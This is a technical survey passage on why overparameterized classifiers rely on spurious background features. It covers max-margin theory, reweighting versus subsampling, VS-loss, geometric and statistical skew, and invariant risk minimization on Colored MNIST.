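Memorization would do no harm if the classifier also learned the invariant feature. Whether it learns that feature depends on which solution has the smaller norm, because unregularized logistic regression on separable data approaches the max-margin classifier. This classifier has the smallest norm among all those that give every training example a margin y·s of at least 1, where s is the score.

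Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights on the invariant and environmental features. These two features alone may leave example i short of the required margin by

m_i = max(0, 1 − y_i(w₁x_inv + w₂x_env))

The noise features have to supply the rest. Since the noise vector has squared length σ², adding m_i to the margin takes a multiple m_i/σ² of that vector, which contributes m_i²/σ² to the squared norm. If the noise vectors are perpendicular, the contributions add up:

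‖w‖² ≈ w₁² + w₂² + (1/σ²) Σ_i m_i²

Suppose the environmental feature has almost no noise, so that it is close to 1 or −1. A classifier with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 gives every majority example a margin of about 1, so those examples need no memorization. Each minority example has a margin of about −1, which is 2 short of the required margin of 1, and memorizing it adds 4/σ² to the squared norm of the weights. The total for n_min minority examples is 4n_min/σ².

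With w₂ = 0, the classifier relies on the invariant feature, which is noisy in every group and has the wrong sign in about 16% of all examples. The best w₁ is about 0.68, and the weights that memorize examples then have a squared norm of about 0.46n/σ², which is proportional to the total number of examples. Relying on the background requires a smaller squared norm when minority examples make up less than about 12% of the data.

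Sagawa and colleagues prove their theorem by comparing separators that use the environmental feature with those that don't. The norm of a separator that uses the feature grows with the number of minority examples, while any separator that avoids the feature must memorize a fixed fraction of the entire training set.

### The theorem and its reach

The theorem requires a majority fraction of at least 1 − 1/2001, at least 100 minority examples, an environmental feature with very little noise, and a limit on the variance of the noise features. Under these conditions, once the number of noise features N is large enough, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability. With no noise features (N = 0), a reweighted classifier has a worst-group error below 1/4 when there is enough data.

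The theorem's conditions are extreme. At most one example in 2,001 may belong to a minority group, so a training set with 100 minority examples needs more than 200,000 examples in total. Waterbirds has a majority fraction of 95%, so the theorem, taken literally, does not apply to it.

The norm formula allows a rough check at other majority fractions. Assume that the environmental feature has no noise, that there are many training examples and far more noise features, and that memorization accounts for nearly all of the norm. Minimizing the formula over w₁ and w₂ then gives these errors on new minority examples:

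| Majority fraction | Minority error |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15.9% |
| 80% | 39% |
| 90% | 58% |
| 95% | 79% |
| 99% | over 99.9% |

The error passes 2/3 at a majority fraction of about 92.5%, so the figure of 1 − 1/2001 seems to reflect the method of proof more than where the failure begins. The error also depends on the information ratio. If the environmental feature is as noisy as the invariant one, the minority error at a majority fraction of 90% is about 35% instead of 58%.

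Bayat and colleagues prove a failure for any majority fraction above 0.501, but they give the environmental feature a different advantage, a large scale, so a small weight on it has a large effect on the score. If the noise features vanish, the classifier in their theorem relies on the invariant feature alone.

The analysis so far concerns linear classifiers. Deng, Yang and colleagues analyze a nonlinear two-layer convolutional network and find that spurious features can also dominate its learning when groups are imbalanced and those features are easy to learn.

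### Why reweighting stops working

The memorization cost of an example does not depend on its weight in the loss. This is why the reweighted models failed. For large margins the logistic loss is close to exp(−m), where m is the margin. Multiplying it by a weight c gives

c · exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log c))

so a weight has the same effect as subtracting a constant from the margin. For the weight ratio of 62 on Waterbirds, log c is about 4.1. Early in training, when margins are around 1, that is a large difference. On separable data, however, the loss keeps falling as the weights of the classifier grow, so the margins increase without limit and a difference of 4.1 becomes negligible. The direction of the classifier approaches the max-margin solution whatever the weights in the loss, as long as they are positive.

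Early stopping and strong ℓ₂ penalties prevent training from reaching that stage, which explains why upweighting worked in the tuned experiments of 2019.

The argument depends on the exponential tail of the loss. *Importance Tempering* (2022) notes that weights can still have an effect in overparameterized models if the loss has a polynomial tail. For a loss of the form m^(−k), a weight c is equivalent to multiplying the margin by c^(−1/k), and the relative effect of this factor does not shrink as margins grow.

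### Throwing data away

Removing a training example removes its term from the norm formula, whereas giving the example any positive weight leaves the term in. Subsampling reduces every group to the size of the smallest. In the Gaussian model, the environmental feature then helps as many examples as it hurts, so by symmetry the best weight on it is zero. The minority error is 15.9%, as in the first row of the table above.

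Subsampling each CelebA group to the size of the smallest, the 1,387 blond men, leaves 5,548 images, or 3.4% of the training set. An overparameterized network trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the smaller reweighted model.

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, give an explanation that does not need noise features. When two classes lie on a line with a gap between them, the max-margin boundary is halfway between the closest examples from opposite classes, so it depends only on the extremes. If the classes are normal with variance 1, the largest deviation toward the other class is about 2.5 on average among 100 examples and about 3.9 among 10,000. With these class sizes, the boundary moves about 0.7 toward the smaller class, which raises that class's error. Equal sample sizes remove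 the shift.

If the classes are uniform on an interval, samples from both reach almost to its end, so subsampling makes no difference. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove similar results for groups, where imbalance tilts the boundary instead of shifting it. The benefit of discarding data thus depends on the shape of the distribution as well as the group sizes.

### Simple balancing on real benchmarks

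Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested subsampling and reweighting on four benchmarks. Their reweighting samples every group equally often. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and benchmark, and ran each five times. The table gives worst-group accuracies. The last column shows how much the average over the four benchmarks falls when only weakly regularized models trained without early stopping can be selected.

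| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Loss with weak regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 9.4 points |
| Group reweighting | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 12.0 points |
| Group subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 1.5 points |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 10.3 points |

The last column is the best evidence that the linear argument also applies to deep networks. Reweighting and group DRO both depend on regularization, while subsampling hardly does. Subsampling is also faster, taking a median of 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO.

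With good regularization, reweighting and subsampling perform about equally well. Idrissi and colleagues point out that early stopping makes the two methods similar. The best reweighted CelebA model stopped after about three passes, when it had trained on the few minority examples many times but on only about 44% of the majority examples.

Group DRO keeps a clear lead on MultiNLI. Only a small share of the dataset's sentence pairs contain a negation, so the spurious correlation is mild, and Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing is too strong a correction. Subsampling discards most of the data to remove a correlation that affects few examples.

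Balancing classes instead of groups requires no attribute labels for training. Reweighting classes raised the average across four benchmarks from 73.5% for ERM to 76.2%. Subsampling classes lowered it to 69.6%, possibly because a random selection from a large class can leave out most of its minority examples.

These results are for carefully tuned models. ERM reaches 85.5% on Waterbirds here, compared with 63.7% in 2019. Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with attribute labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the average across the four benchmarks fell by 10.4 points for subsampling and 17.2 points for group reweighting. Subsampling therefore still needs some validation data with attribute labels, even though it removes most of the need for regularization.

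### Losses that change the margins

Discarding 96% of a data set is a high price. Another option is to keep all the data and change the loss so that the limit of training is no longer the ordinary max-margin classifier. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, propose the vector-scaling loss, or VS-loss. For an example in group g with score s, it is

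ω_g · log(1 + exp(ι_g − Δ_g · y·s))

The factor ω_g is an ordinary weight, ι_g shifts the score, and Δ_g multiplies it. Kini and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers on separable data, ω_g and ι_g have no effect on the limit. The factor Δ_g does, because the requirement y·s ≥ 1 becomes

y·s ≥ 1/Δ_g

so a smaller Δ_g forces a larger margin for the group. Suppose Δ_g equals the group's share of the data, with 95% majority and 5% minority examples. The required margins are then about 1.05 and 20. Memorizing a minority example that the background misclassifies becomes far more expensive, and using the invariant feature becomes correspondingly more attractive.

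At the start of training, while all scores are near zero, multiplying by a small Δ_g shrinks the gradient from the minority examples, as if they had a small weight. A larger ι_g for the minority counteracts this and speeds up training, but does not affect the limit.

Kini and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds for 300 passes and measured worst-group accuracy at the end, when overparameterization should do the most harm. The ordinary loss gave 68.1%, shifts alone 70.1%, and the VS-loss 76.7%. Group DRO gave 75.2% with the ordinary loss and 79.9% with multiplied scores. The gains support the theory, but all are well below the 89.1% that Idrissi and colleagues reached by subsampling and tuning.

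Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, prove guarantees for worst-group error. Their model has d features in total, each with variance 1. The invariant features have mean yμ_c and the environmental ones aμ_s, where μ_c and μ_s are vectors, and the squared lengths of these vectors measure the strength of the two signals. With R₊ = ‖μ_c‖² + ‖μ_s‖² and Δ_g roughly equal to the group's share, the worst-group error of the VS-loss is at most

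Q(c·R₊/√d)

where c is a constant and Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. If R₊ grows faster than √d, the error goes to zero, and the bound does not depend on how small the minority is. With Δ_g = 1 for every group, no choice of weights and shifts prevents failure in the hard cases. When the two signals are equally strong and the imbalance grows quickly enough, the worst-group error stays above a fixed positive level. In simulations with 200 examples, the error of the VS-loss approached zero as d increased, while the error with Δ_g = 1 did not fall.

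The positive result requires ‖μ_c‖ ≥ ‖μ_s‖, so the invariant signal must be at least as strong as the environmental one. Sagawa and colleagues proved their failure result for an environmental feature that is much clearer than the invariant one, and Behnia and colleagues do not show that the VS-loss works in that case. The positive result also requires d to exceed a constant times n² log n. For the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds, n² log n is about 195 million. Behnia and colleagues believe that a better proof could relax this condition.

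### Regularization and simplicity in regression

The results so far concern classifiers trained to separate the data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies ordinary training in linear regression. Each input has d invariant and d environmental features. The label is a linear function of the invariant features plus random noise, so the environmental features add no information once the invariant ones are known. In the Gaussian classification model, by contrast, the environmental features help even a classifier that knows x_inv.

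Bombari and Mondelli measure how much a model relies on the background by replacing the object in a picture with an unrelated one. For example, a truck might replace a boat on blue water, with the water left unchanged. They then take the covariance between the model's output on the new picture and the original label. This covariance is zero if the model ignores the background.

Without regularization, and with more than 2d examples, this covariance is zero on average over the label noise. Least squares recovers the true weights plus an error that comes only from that noise. Ridge regression, which is least squares with an ℓ₂ penalty of strength λ, changes the result. Suppose there is one feature of each kind, both have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the label equals the invariant feature. With unlimited data, the ridge solutions are:

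| Penalty λ | Invariant weight | Environmental weight | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Splitting weight between two correlated features reduces the norm. The weights (0.5, 0.5) have half the squared norm of (1, 0) and give almost the same predictions. A very large penalty shrinks both weights, and the covariance falls again.

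Bombari and Mondelli show that, with enough data and uncorrelated invariant features of equal variance, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test error lies in the range where the covariance is positive and still rising. Someone who tunes λ on data like the training data will therefore choose a model that relies partly on the background.

The analysis also gives a precise meaning to the common remark that networks prefer "simple" features. A background is simple if a few directions account for most of its variance, as when large areas of a picture share one color. In an experiment with boats and trucks from the image collection CIFAR-10, models relied less on backgrounds whose variance was spread more evenly across directions.

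Overparameterization enters through random features. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, when the number of random features p is large enough, the model makes nearly the same predictions as ridge regression on the original inputs with a penalty of

λ̃ = 2μ̃²d/(μ₁²n) + 2dλ/(μ₁²p)

μ₁ measures the linear part of the function that produces the random features, and μ̃ measures the nonlinear part. The first term is positive even when λ = 0, so an overparameterized model without explicit regularization acts like a regularized one and relies on the background. With d = 400 and n = 2,000, the common tanh function gives an effective penalty of about 0.05 and a clearly positive covariance, while a function closer to linear gives an effective penalty of about 0.005 and a covariance near zero.

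When λ = 0, the formula does not contain p, so it does not imply that reliance keeps growing as a large model gets larger. It also describes a covariance over the whole population, which can be small even when a rare group has a high error.

The harmful effect of the penalty here does not necessarily contradict the 2019 results, in which a strong ℓ₂ penalty greatly improved group DRO, because the training methods differ. Bombari and Mondelli study ordinary training on correlated data, and in their model the covariance is zero at every penalty if the invariant and environmental features are uncorrelated. Group DRO weakens the correlation by giving minority examples more weight, so the penalty should do less to increase the classifier's reliance on the background.

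## Failure when invariant features fully determine the label

In the Gaussian model of the previous section, the invariant feature has the wrong sign in about 16% of examples, so the background adds useful information. In bird photographs, by contrast, the bird determines the label whatever the background, so a classifier that used only the bird could in principle make no errors. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why classifiers use the background anyway in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*.

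The first experiment reproduced the failure in a max-margin linear classifier that separates the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The classifier's input was 50,000 random features computed from each image, enough to fit the training data perfectly, plus one number, 100 or −100, that stood in for the background. When this number always indicated the wrong class in the test data, accuracy was lower the more strongly the number had correlated with the label in training.

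### Five constraints on an easy task

A task can be difficult in many ways that make a classifier fail. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore define an "easy-to-learn" task by five constraints, each of which rules out a known cause of failure.

| Constraint | Failure it rules out |
|---|---|
| The invariant features determine the label in every environment | The background supplies information that noisy invariant features lack |
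| The invariant features have the same distribution in every environment | Test examples lie closer to the true boundary than any training example, like a half-hidden camel |
| Given the label, the invariant and environmental features are independent | The two kinds of feature form a joint pattern that holds only in training |
| The environmental feature is a single number with two values in training, B and −B | Many weak environmental features add up to a nearly perfect predictor |
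| The input lists the two kinds of feature separately | One coordinate mixes both, and the classifier cannot use the invariant part without the other |

The last row is the least obvious. Suppose the input is (y, y + x_env), where x_env is 0.5 or −0.5. The second coordinate always has the same sign as y, so the max-margin classifier uses it, with weights (0.8, 0.4), and becomes sensitive to x_env. Nagarajan and colleagues produced a similar failure by adding the same line to one color channel of every picture in CIFAR-10, regardless of class. When they made the line brighter at test time, the accuracy of a ResNet fell by roughly 27% or more.

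Real tasks rarely meet all five constraints. The second is especially unrealistic, as Nagarajan and colleagues admit, because the mix of cows and camels varies from place to place. But if a classifier still fails under these constraints, the cause must be more basic than the five failures in the table.

### Four points without a failure

The simplest task that meets the constraints has x_inv = y, and x_env = yB with probability p or −yB with probability 1 − p. The data then consist of four points, one for each group. If w_inv and w_env are the weights, the max-margin classifier has the smallest w_inv² + w_env² that satisfies

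w_inv + B·w_env ≥ 1 (majority groups)

w_inv − B·w_env ≥ 1 (minority groups)

Adding the two lines gives w_inv ≥ 1, so the solution is w_inv = 1 and w_env = 0. The classifier ignores the background even when p is 0.999, because the margin constraints do not depend on how many examples lie at each point. The failure does not occur here, even though these four points seem to contain everything essential about cows, camels and their backgrounds.

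### Geometric skew

The four points don't capture differences in how hard examples are to classify. Nagarajan and colleagues fitted max-margin classifiers to the invariant features alone, using random features of MNIST and of two CIFAR-10 classes, and found that the classifier's norm grew with the number of training examples. Let ‖w_all‖ be the smallest norm of a classifier that gives every training example a margin of at least 1 without using the environmental feature, and let ‖w_min‖ be the smallest norm when only the minority examples need that margin. Because the minority is small, ‖w_min‖ can be much smaller than ‖w_all‖, a gap that Nagarajan and colleagues call a geometric skew.

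The skew makes a shortcut cheaper in terms of the norm. Let B = 1. A classifier that ignores the background needs a squared norm of ‖w_all‖². Another option, as in the Gaussian model, is to set w_env = 1, which leaves only the minority examples short of the required margin, by 2. Here the invariant weights can supply the difference, without making the majority margins worse. This takes about twice the norm ‖w_min‖, for a total squared norm of

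1 + 4‖w_min‖²

Suppose there is one invariant feature, drawn from the same distribution in every group. The majority has more examples, so its closest example is likely to be nearer the boundary, say at x_inv = 0.1y, compared with 0.5y in the minority. Then ‖w_all‖ = 10 and ‖w_min‖ = 2, and the squared norm is 100 without the background and 17 with the shortcut. The max-margin classifier has an even lower squared norm of 11.6, with w_inv = 3.33 and w_env = 0.67. It classifies every training example correctly but misclassifies any new minority example whose invariant feature has the correct sign but a magnitude below 0.2.

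For any easy-to-learn task with B = 1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, apart from some small correction terms,

1 − 2√(‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖) ≤ w_env ≤ ‖w_all‖/‖w_min‖ − 1

The upper bound holds because the background lowers the minority margins by w_env, so the invariant weights must supply a margin of 1 + w_env on those examples. Their norm must therefore be at least (1 + w_env)‖w_min‖. This cannot exceed ‖w_all‖, since a classifier with norm ‖w_all‖ already exists.

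If the norm ratio ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ is 0.04, the environmental weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers a majority example's margin by at least 1.2, so an example with a margin of 1 is misclassified. If the ratio is 0.9, the weight is at most about 0.11, and reversing the background changes the margin by no more than 0.22. The proof supports a tighter lower bound, 1 − 2‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖, which gives 0.92 instead of 0.6 for a ratio of 0.04. In the example above, where the ratio is 0.2, the published lower bound is 0.11, the tighter one is about 0.6, and the actual weight is 0.67.

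The effect can be large in non-image data. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict obesity from features such as height, weight and habits, and it made no test errors on the original data. They then selected training examples so that public transport use matched the label in 581 cases and contradicted it in 10. A classifier trained on these examples was right for 99.5% of the test examples that followed this correlation and 57.2% of those that did not.

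A geometric skew can also involve a correlation that is invisible to the eye. In another experiment, a ResNet learned to tell cats from dogs using 18,000 pictures, all bluish except for about 20 greenish ones. The tint was independent of the label, but accuracy fell by roughly 20% or more when every test picture was greenish. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference between the blue and green channels. In a bluish picture, this difference is a copy of the image, which a classifier can use to recognize the animal. In a greenish picture, it is a negative copy, so relying on it pushes the classifier toward the wrong label.

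### Why the norm grows, and when the weight does harm

Nagarajan and colleagues do not explain why the norm grows, but they suspect that larger samples contain more examples that are rare and difficult. This fits Chaudhuri and colleagues' finding that larger groups have more extreme examples if their distribution has tails, as the normal distribution does. If the extremes of the majority and minority groups differ by more than about twice the strength of the environmental signal, the max-margin classifier converges to one that uses the background.

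Chaudhuri and colleagues also reduced the internal features of a network trained on Waterbirds to four dimensions and found that the groups had tails. A linear classifier trained on these four dimensions reached 66% worst-group accuracy with all the data and 89% with balanced groups. Tails are therefore a plausible cause of the skew in this benchmark, though other causes could produce the same gain.

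A positive environmental weight does not always cause errors, because the invariant weights may outweigh it. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, with an example that has a positive environmental weight and 100% test accuracy. They then prove a stronger result for inputs that contain an invariant feature equal to y, an environmental feature of size B, and many noise features. If the minority is small, and B and the number of noise features are large enough, the max-margin classifier relies more on the environmental feature than on the invariant one, and its accuracy on new minority examples is no better than chance.

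This is the memorization argument of the previous section, applied to an invariant feature that fully determines the label. The argument does not require an overparameterized model. In one experiment, Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier with 300 weights on 1,000 examples, with B = 10 and a 90% majority. The classifier fitted all of the training data but correctly classified only about 30% of new minority examples.

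Puli and colleagues conclude that large margins are the wrong goal for such tasks. An invariant feature that determines the label can give every example the same margin, whereas a shortcut gives majority examples larger margins than minority ones. One of their remedies adds a penalty λf(x)² to the loss, where f(x) is the classifier's score, so that increasing a margin beyond a certain point raises the loss. This penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 81.4% on CelebA, with group labels used only for tuning. These gains support the margin explanation, although both figures are below group DRO's best results.

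### Statistical skew

Gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier only in the limit, and training stops long before then. Nagarajan and colleagues found that this causes a second failure, even on the four points.

At the start all weights are zero and every example has the same loss. The first gradient step therefore moves the weights in the direction of the average of y·x. For the invariant feature this average is 1. For the environmental feature it is

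pB − (1 − p)B = (2p − 1)B

With p = 0.9 and B = 1, the environmental weight grows 0.8 times as fast as the invariant weight. Later steps can correct this, but by then the losses are small and so are the gradients. For the exponential loss exp(−y·s), where s is the score, and very small steps, the weights have an exact solution. If t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, then

w_inv + w_env = ln(1 + 2pt)

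w_inv − w_env = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

For p = 0.9 this gives:

| Training time t | w_inv | w_env | w_env / w_inv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The environmental weight never falls, and it approaches ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), or 1.10, where the gradients from the majority and the minority cancel. The ratio of the environmental weight to the invariant weight shrinks only because the invariant weight keeps growing, like ln t. With a step size of 0.001, reaching t = 1,000 takes a million steps, and the ratio does not fall below 1% until t is about 10⁴⁸.

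Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew. They prove that in any easy-to-learn task without a geometric skew, the ratio of the environmental part of the score to the invariant part decays only as 1/ln t. The constant multiplying 1/ln t is zero when p = 0.5 and increases with p. For p = 0.99, the ratio on the four points at t = 1,000 is 0.43 instead of 0.17.

This does not lower worst-group accuracy on the four points themselves, because the ratio is always below 1 and the classifier is therefore right in all four groups. At t = 1,000 with p = 0.9, the environmental feature would have to become almost six times as strong before the classifier got minority examples wrong. Worst-group accuracy can fall if the data within the groups change, or if some examples have a weak invariant feature.

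Balancing the data by drawing minority examples more often brings p back to 0.5 and removes the statistical skew. It leaves the geometric skew unchanged, because repeated examples add no new margin constraints. This agrees with the reweighting results of the previous section.

### Isolating the statistical skew by duplication

Ordinary data contain both skews, so Nagarajan and colleagues built a data set with only the statistical skew. They took 30,000 MNIST digits and made two copies of each. An extra channel matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. These 60,000 images formed the control set, which has neither skew because both groups contain the same digits. For the second set, they duplicated majority images until these outnumbered minority images 10 to 1, for a total of 330,000 images. The duplicates create a correlation without adding new digits, so the geometry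 stays the same.

They trained a fully connected network on each set and tested it with extra channels of different strengths, either all matching the label or all contradicting it. The network trained with duplicates lost more accuracy under these changes. A ResNet on CIFAR-10 gave the same result, with colored lines as the environmental feature and 405,000 duplicates added to a control set of 50,000.

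The design is persuasive because the two sets differ only in how often examples appear. But the ResNet trained on the control set was not completely robust either, and Nagarajan and colleagues suspect further causes specific to neural networks. Their theorems cover only linear classifiers. For networks, they measured how far the weights move from their starting values instead of the norm.

### Label noise

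Even if the bird determines the correct label, the recorded label may be wrong. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, show that such mistakes make the background more attractive. Suppose that the environmental feature agrees with the correct label in a share γ of n examples, and that a share η of the labels is then flipped at random. A classifier based on the invariant features has to memorize the flipped examples, a share η. One based on the environmental feature has to memorize every example in which that feature disagrees with the recorded label, a share (1 − γ)(1 − η) + γη. The difference is

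(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)

With n = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and no noise, the environmental classifier must memorize 10 examples and the invariant one none. With 25% noise, they must memorize 255 and 250, so the invariant classifier's advantage halves from 10 examples to 5. If the environmental feature needs a smaller weight than the invariant one, this reduction can be enough to give the environmental classifier the lower norm. In a simulation with γ = 0.99, Qiao and Low found almost no minority errors without noise and more as the noise increased.

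Label noise violates the first of the five constraints, so it cannot explain failures on clean data. With 10% noise on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 61.4% for ERM and from 84.9% to 61.9% for Group DRO. It fell from 87.0% to 58.8% for IRM, which in theory resists memorizing noisy labels. The practical importance of label noise is uncertain, and Qiao and Low found no clear evidence that robustness to it improves results on real data.

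### Simplicity bias

A better-known explanation is that neural networks prefer simple features. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define a feature's simplicity as the fewest linear pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that feature. In one of their data sets, a single threshold on the first coordinate separates the classes. Each of the other coordinates separates them equally well but needs four thresholds, because the classes alternate in five bands along it.

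Networks trained on these data used only the first coordinate. When Shah and colleagues shuffled that coordinate between examples, performance dropped to chance, whereas shuffling all the others made no difference. They found the same behavior with pictures made by stacking a handwritten digit on a photograph of a car or truck. The digit and the vehicle each determined the label, but the networks ignored the vehicle.

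This explanation does not show why classifiers fail in the tasks of Nagarajan and colleagues, where a linear boundary on the invariant features is enough to predict the label and the environmental feature is sometimes wrong. The margin argument does not explain the results of Shah and colleagues either, because a boundary that used all the coordinates would have had a larger margin than the one their networks learned.

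Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes only the beginning of training and does not explain why a network fails to learn the more predictive feature later.

### How networks learn the two features over time

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) partly answers this objection. Each input consists of d numbers, each 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal. These two numbers are the invariant features. They therefore determine the label completely, but neither is informative on its own, so a network has to combine them. The third number is the environmental feature, which agrees with the label except in a share λ of the examples.

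In a two-layer network, the weights on both kinds of feature grow exponentially at first. The environmental weights have a head start that increases with d, so the network's prediction soon follows the environmental feature. Majority examples then have large margins and contribute little to the gradient, which suppresses the learning of the invariant feature. If λ shrinks faster than 1/log d, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as d grows. This happens even when there is enough training data to learn the invariant feature if the environmental feature were absent.

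If λ stays constant, the environmental weights stop growing when the majority margin reaches about ln((1 − λ)/λ), where the gradients from the two groups balance. This resembles the limit in the statistical skew. In a simplified model with one neuron, the invariant weight then grows exponentially at a rate of

2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

which is 0.40 with 10% minority examples and 0.09 with 1%. The network can therefore recover, but a rarer minority makes it take longer. LaBonte and Muthukumar have not proved this for a full network. In their simulations with a large enough minority, some neurons picked up the invariant feature after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Other neurons kept the environmental feature.

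Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) had observed the same division of neurons on similar data in *Complexity Matters*. With an unlimited supply of new examples, their networks eventually learned the invariant feature perfectly, even when the environmental feature matched the label 99% of the time. Simpler environmental features delayed this learning, and with limited data the delay led to worse final performance. However, the networks learned both features at the same time when both had a hierarchical structure, in which learning one part helps with the next.

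*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that the environmental feature has a similar early advantage in the neural tangent kernel regime, which approximates a very wide network as a linear model.

The training procedure also affects the outcome. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that, on data of the kind that Qiu and colleagues introduced, Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, learned the invariant feature more fully than ordinary stochastic gradient descent and relied less on the environmental one. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) attributes the benefit of large steps to sudden, large updates that undo a neuron's growing use of the environmental feature, presumably after errors on minority examples. Puli and colleagues found that changing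 only the step size and weight penalty changed the worst-group accuracy of ERM on CelebA by more than 20 points. They attribute this to large steps and strong penalties keeping margins from growing.

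## Colored MNIST and invariant risk minimization

Unlike group DRO, invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires only the environment of each training example, not attribute annotations. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced IRM in 2019 together with Colored MNIST, a data set in which the environmental feature predicts the training labels better than the invariant feature does.

### Building the data set

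Arjovsky and colleagues gave each grayscale digit in MNIST a binary label and a color in three steps:

1. Assign a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the digits 5–9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
3. Color the image red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but with probability p_e use the other color instead.

The probability p_e is 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. Since the color follows the final label, including any flip in step 2, it contains information about the label that the digit lacks. If both labels are equally common, the environments look like this:

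| Environment | Accuracy of color alone | Accuracy of digit alone | Size of each group where color matches label | Size of each group where it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, p_e = 0.1 | 90% | 75% | 45% | 5% |
| Training, p_e = 0.2 | 80% | 75% | 40% | 10% |
| Test, p_e = 0.9 | 10% | 75% | 5% | 45% |

When the digit and the color indicate different labels, the color is right in 75% of cases in the first training environment and 57% in the second. The most accurate classifier for the training data therefore always predicts the label that the color indicates. Its accuracy averages 85% across the training environments and is 10% in the test environment.

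The digit and the color are independent given the label, so each group, such as green images with label 1, has the same distribution in all three environments. Only the group sizes differ. By the mixture argument of the first section, test accuracy is therefore at least the worst-group accuracy, which is 75% for the digit classifier and 0% for the color classifier.

Group DRO would suit this problem if the color annotations were available. Protecting against the worst training environment, instead of the worst group, does not work, because color matches the label in 80% to 90% of cases in every mixture of the two training environments, and the test environment is far outside that range. Writing it as a combination of the two would require weights of 8 and −7. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) reports a test accuracy of 15.2% for this kind of worst-environment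 training, compared with 10.5% for ERM.

### The invariance constraint

IRM divides the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a score. If R_e is the expected loss in environment e, the problem is

minimize over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ)

subject to: w has the lowest R_e(w∘Φ) of all classifiers, in every training environment e

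where w∘Φ means applying Φ first and then w. For the usual losses, the best score for given features depends only on how likely each label is. The constraint therefore holds when the same features imply the same label probabilities in every training environment.

Color violates this constraint. A red image has label 1 with a probability of 90% in the first training environment and 80% in the second, so no single w is optimal in both. Color and digit together also violate it, since a green 7 has label 1 with a probability of 25% in the first environment and 43% in the second. The digit alone satisfies the constraint, since a 7 has label 1 with a probability of 75% in both environments. A representation that maps every image to the same value also satisfies it, but has a higher loss than the digit, so it is not the minimizer.

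### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

Solving this problem directly is hard, because checking the constraint for a single Φ takes a separate optimization in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty. They first considered penalizing the distance between w and the best classifier for each environment. If Φ multiplies the environmental feature by a small number c, though, the best classifier can undo this with a weight proportional to 1/c. The distance then grows as c approaches zero and drops suddenly at c = 0, the value they wanted.

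Their practical version, IRMv1, uses a slope instead. Φ now produces the score itself, and w is just the number 1:

minimize over Φ: Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

The derivative is zero if multiplying all scores by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the loss in that environment. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the label y, the digit class and the color are each 1 or −1, and the loss is ½(s − y)², where s is the score. If the score is c times the color, the derivative in environment e is c² − c·b_e. Here b_e is the average product of color and label, which is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second.

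| Score | Derivative, p_e = 0.1 | Derivative, p_e = 0.2 | Sum of the two losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × color | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 × digit class | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

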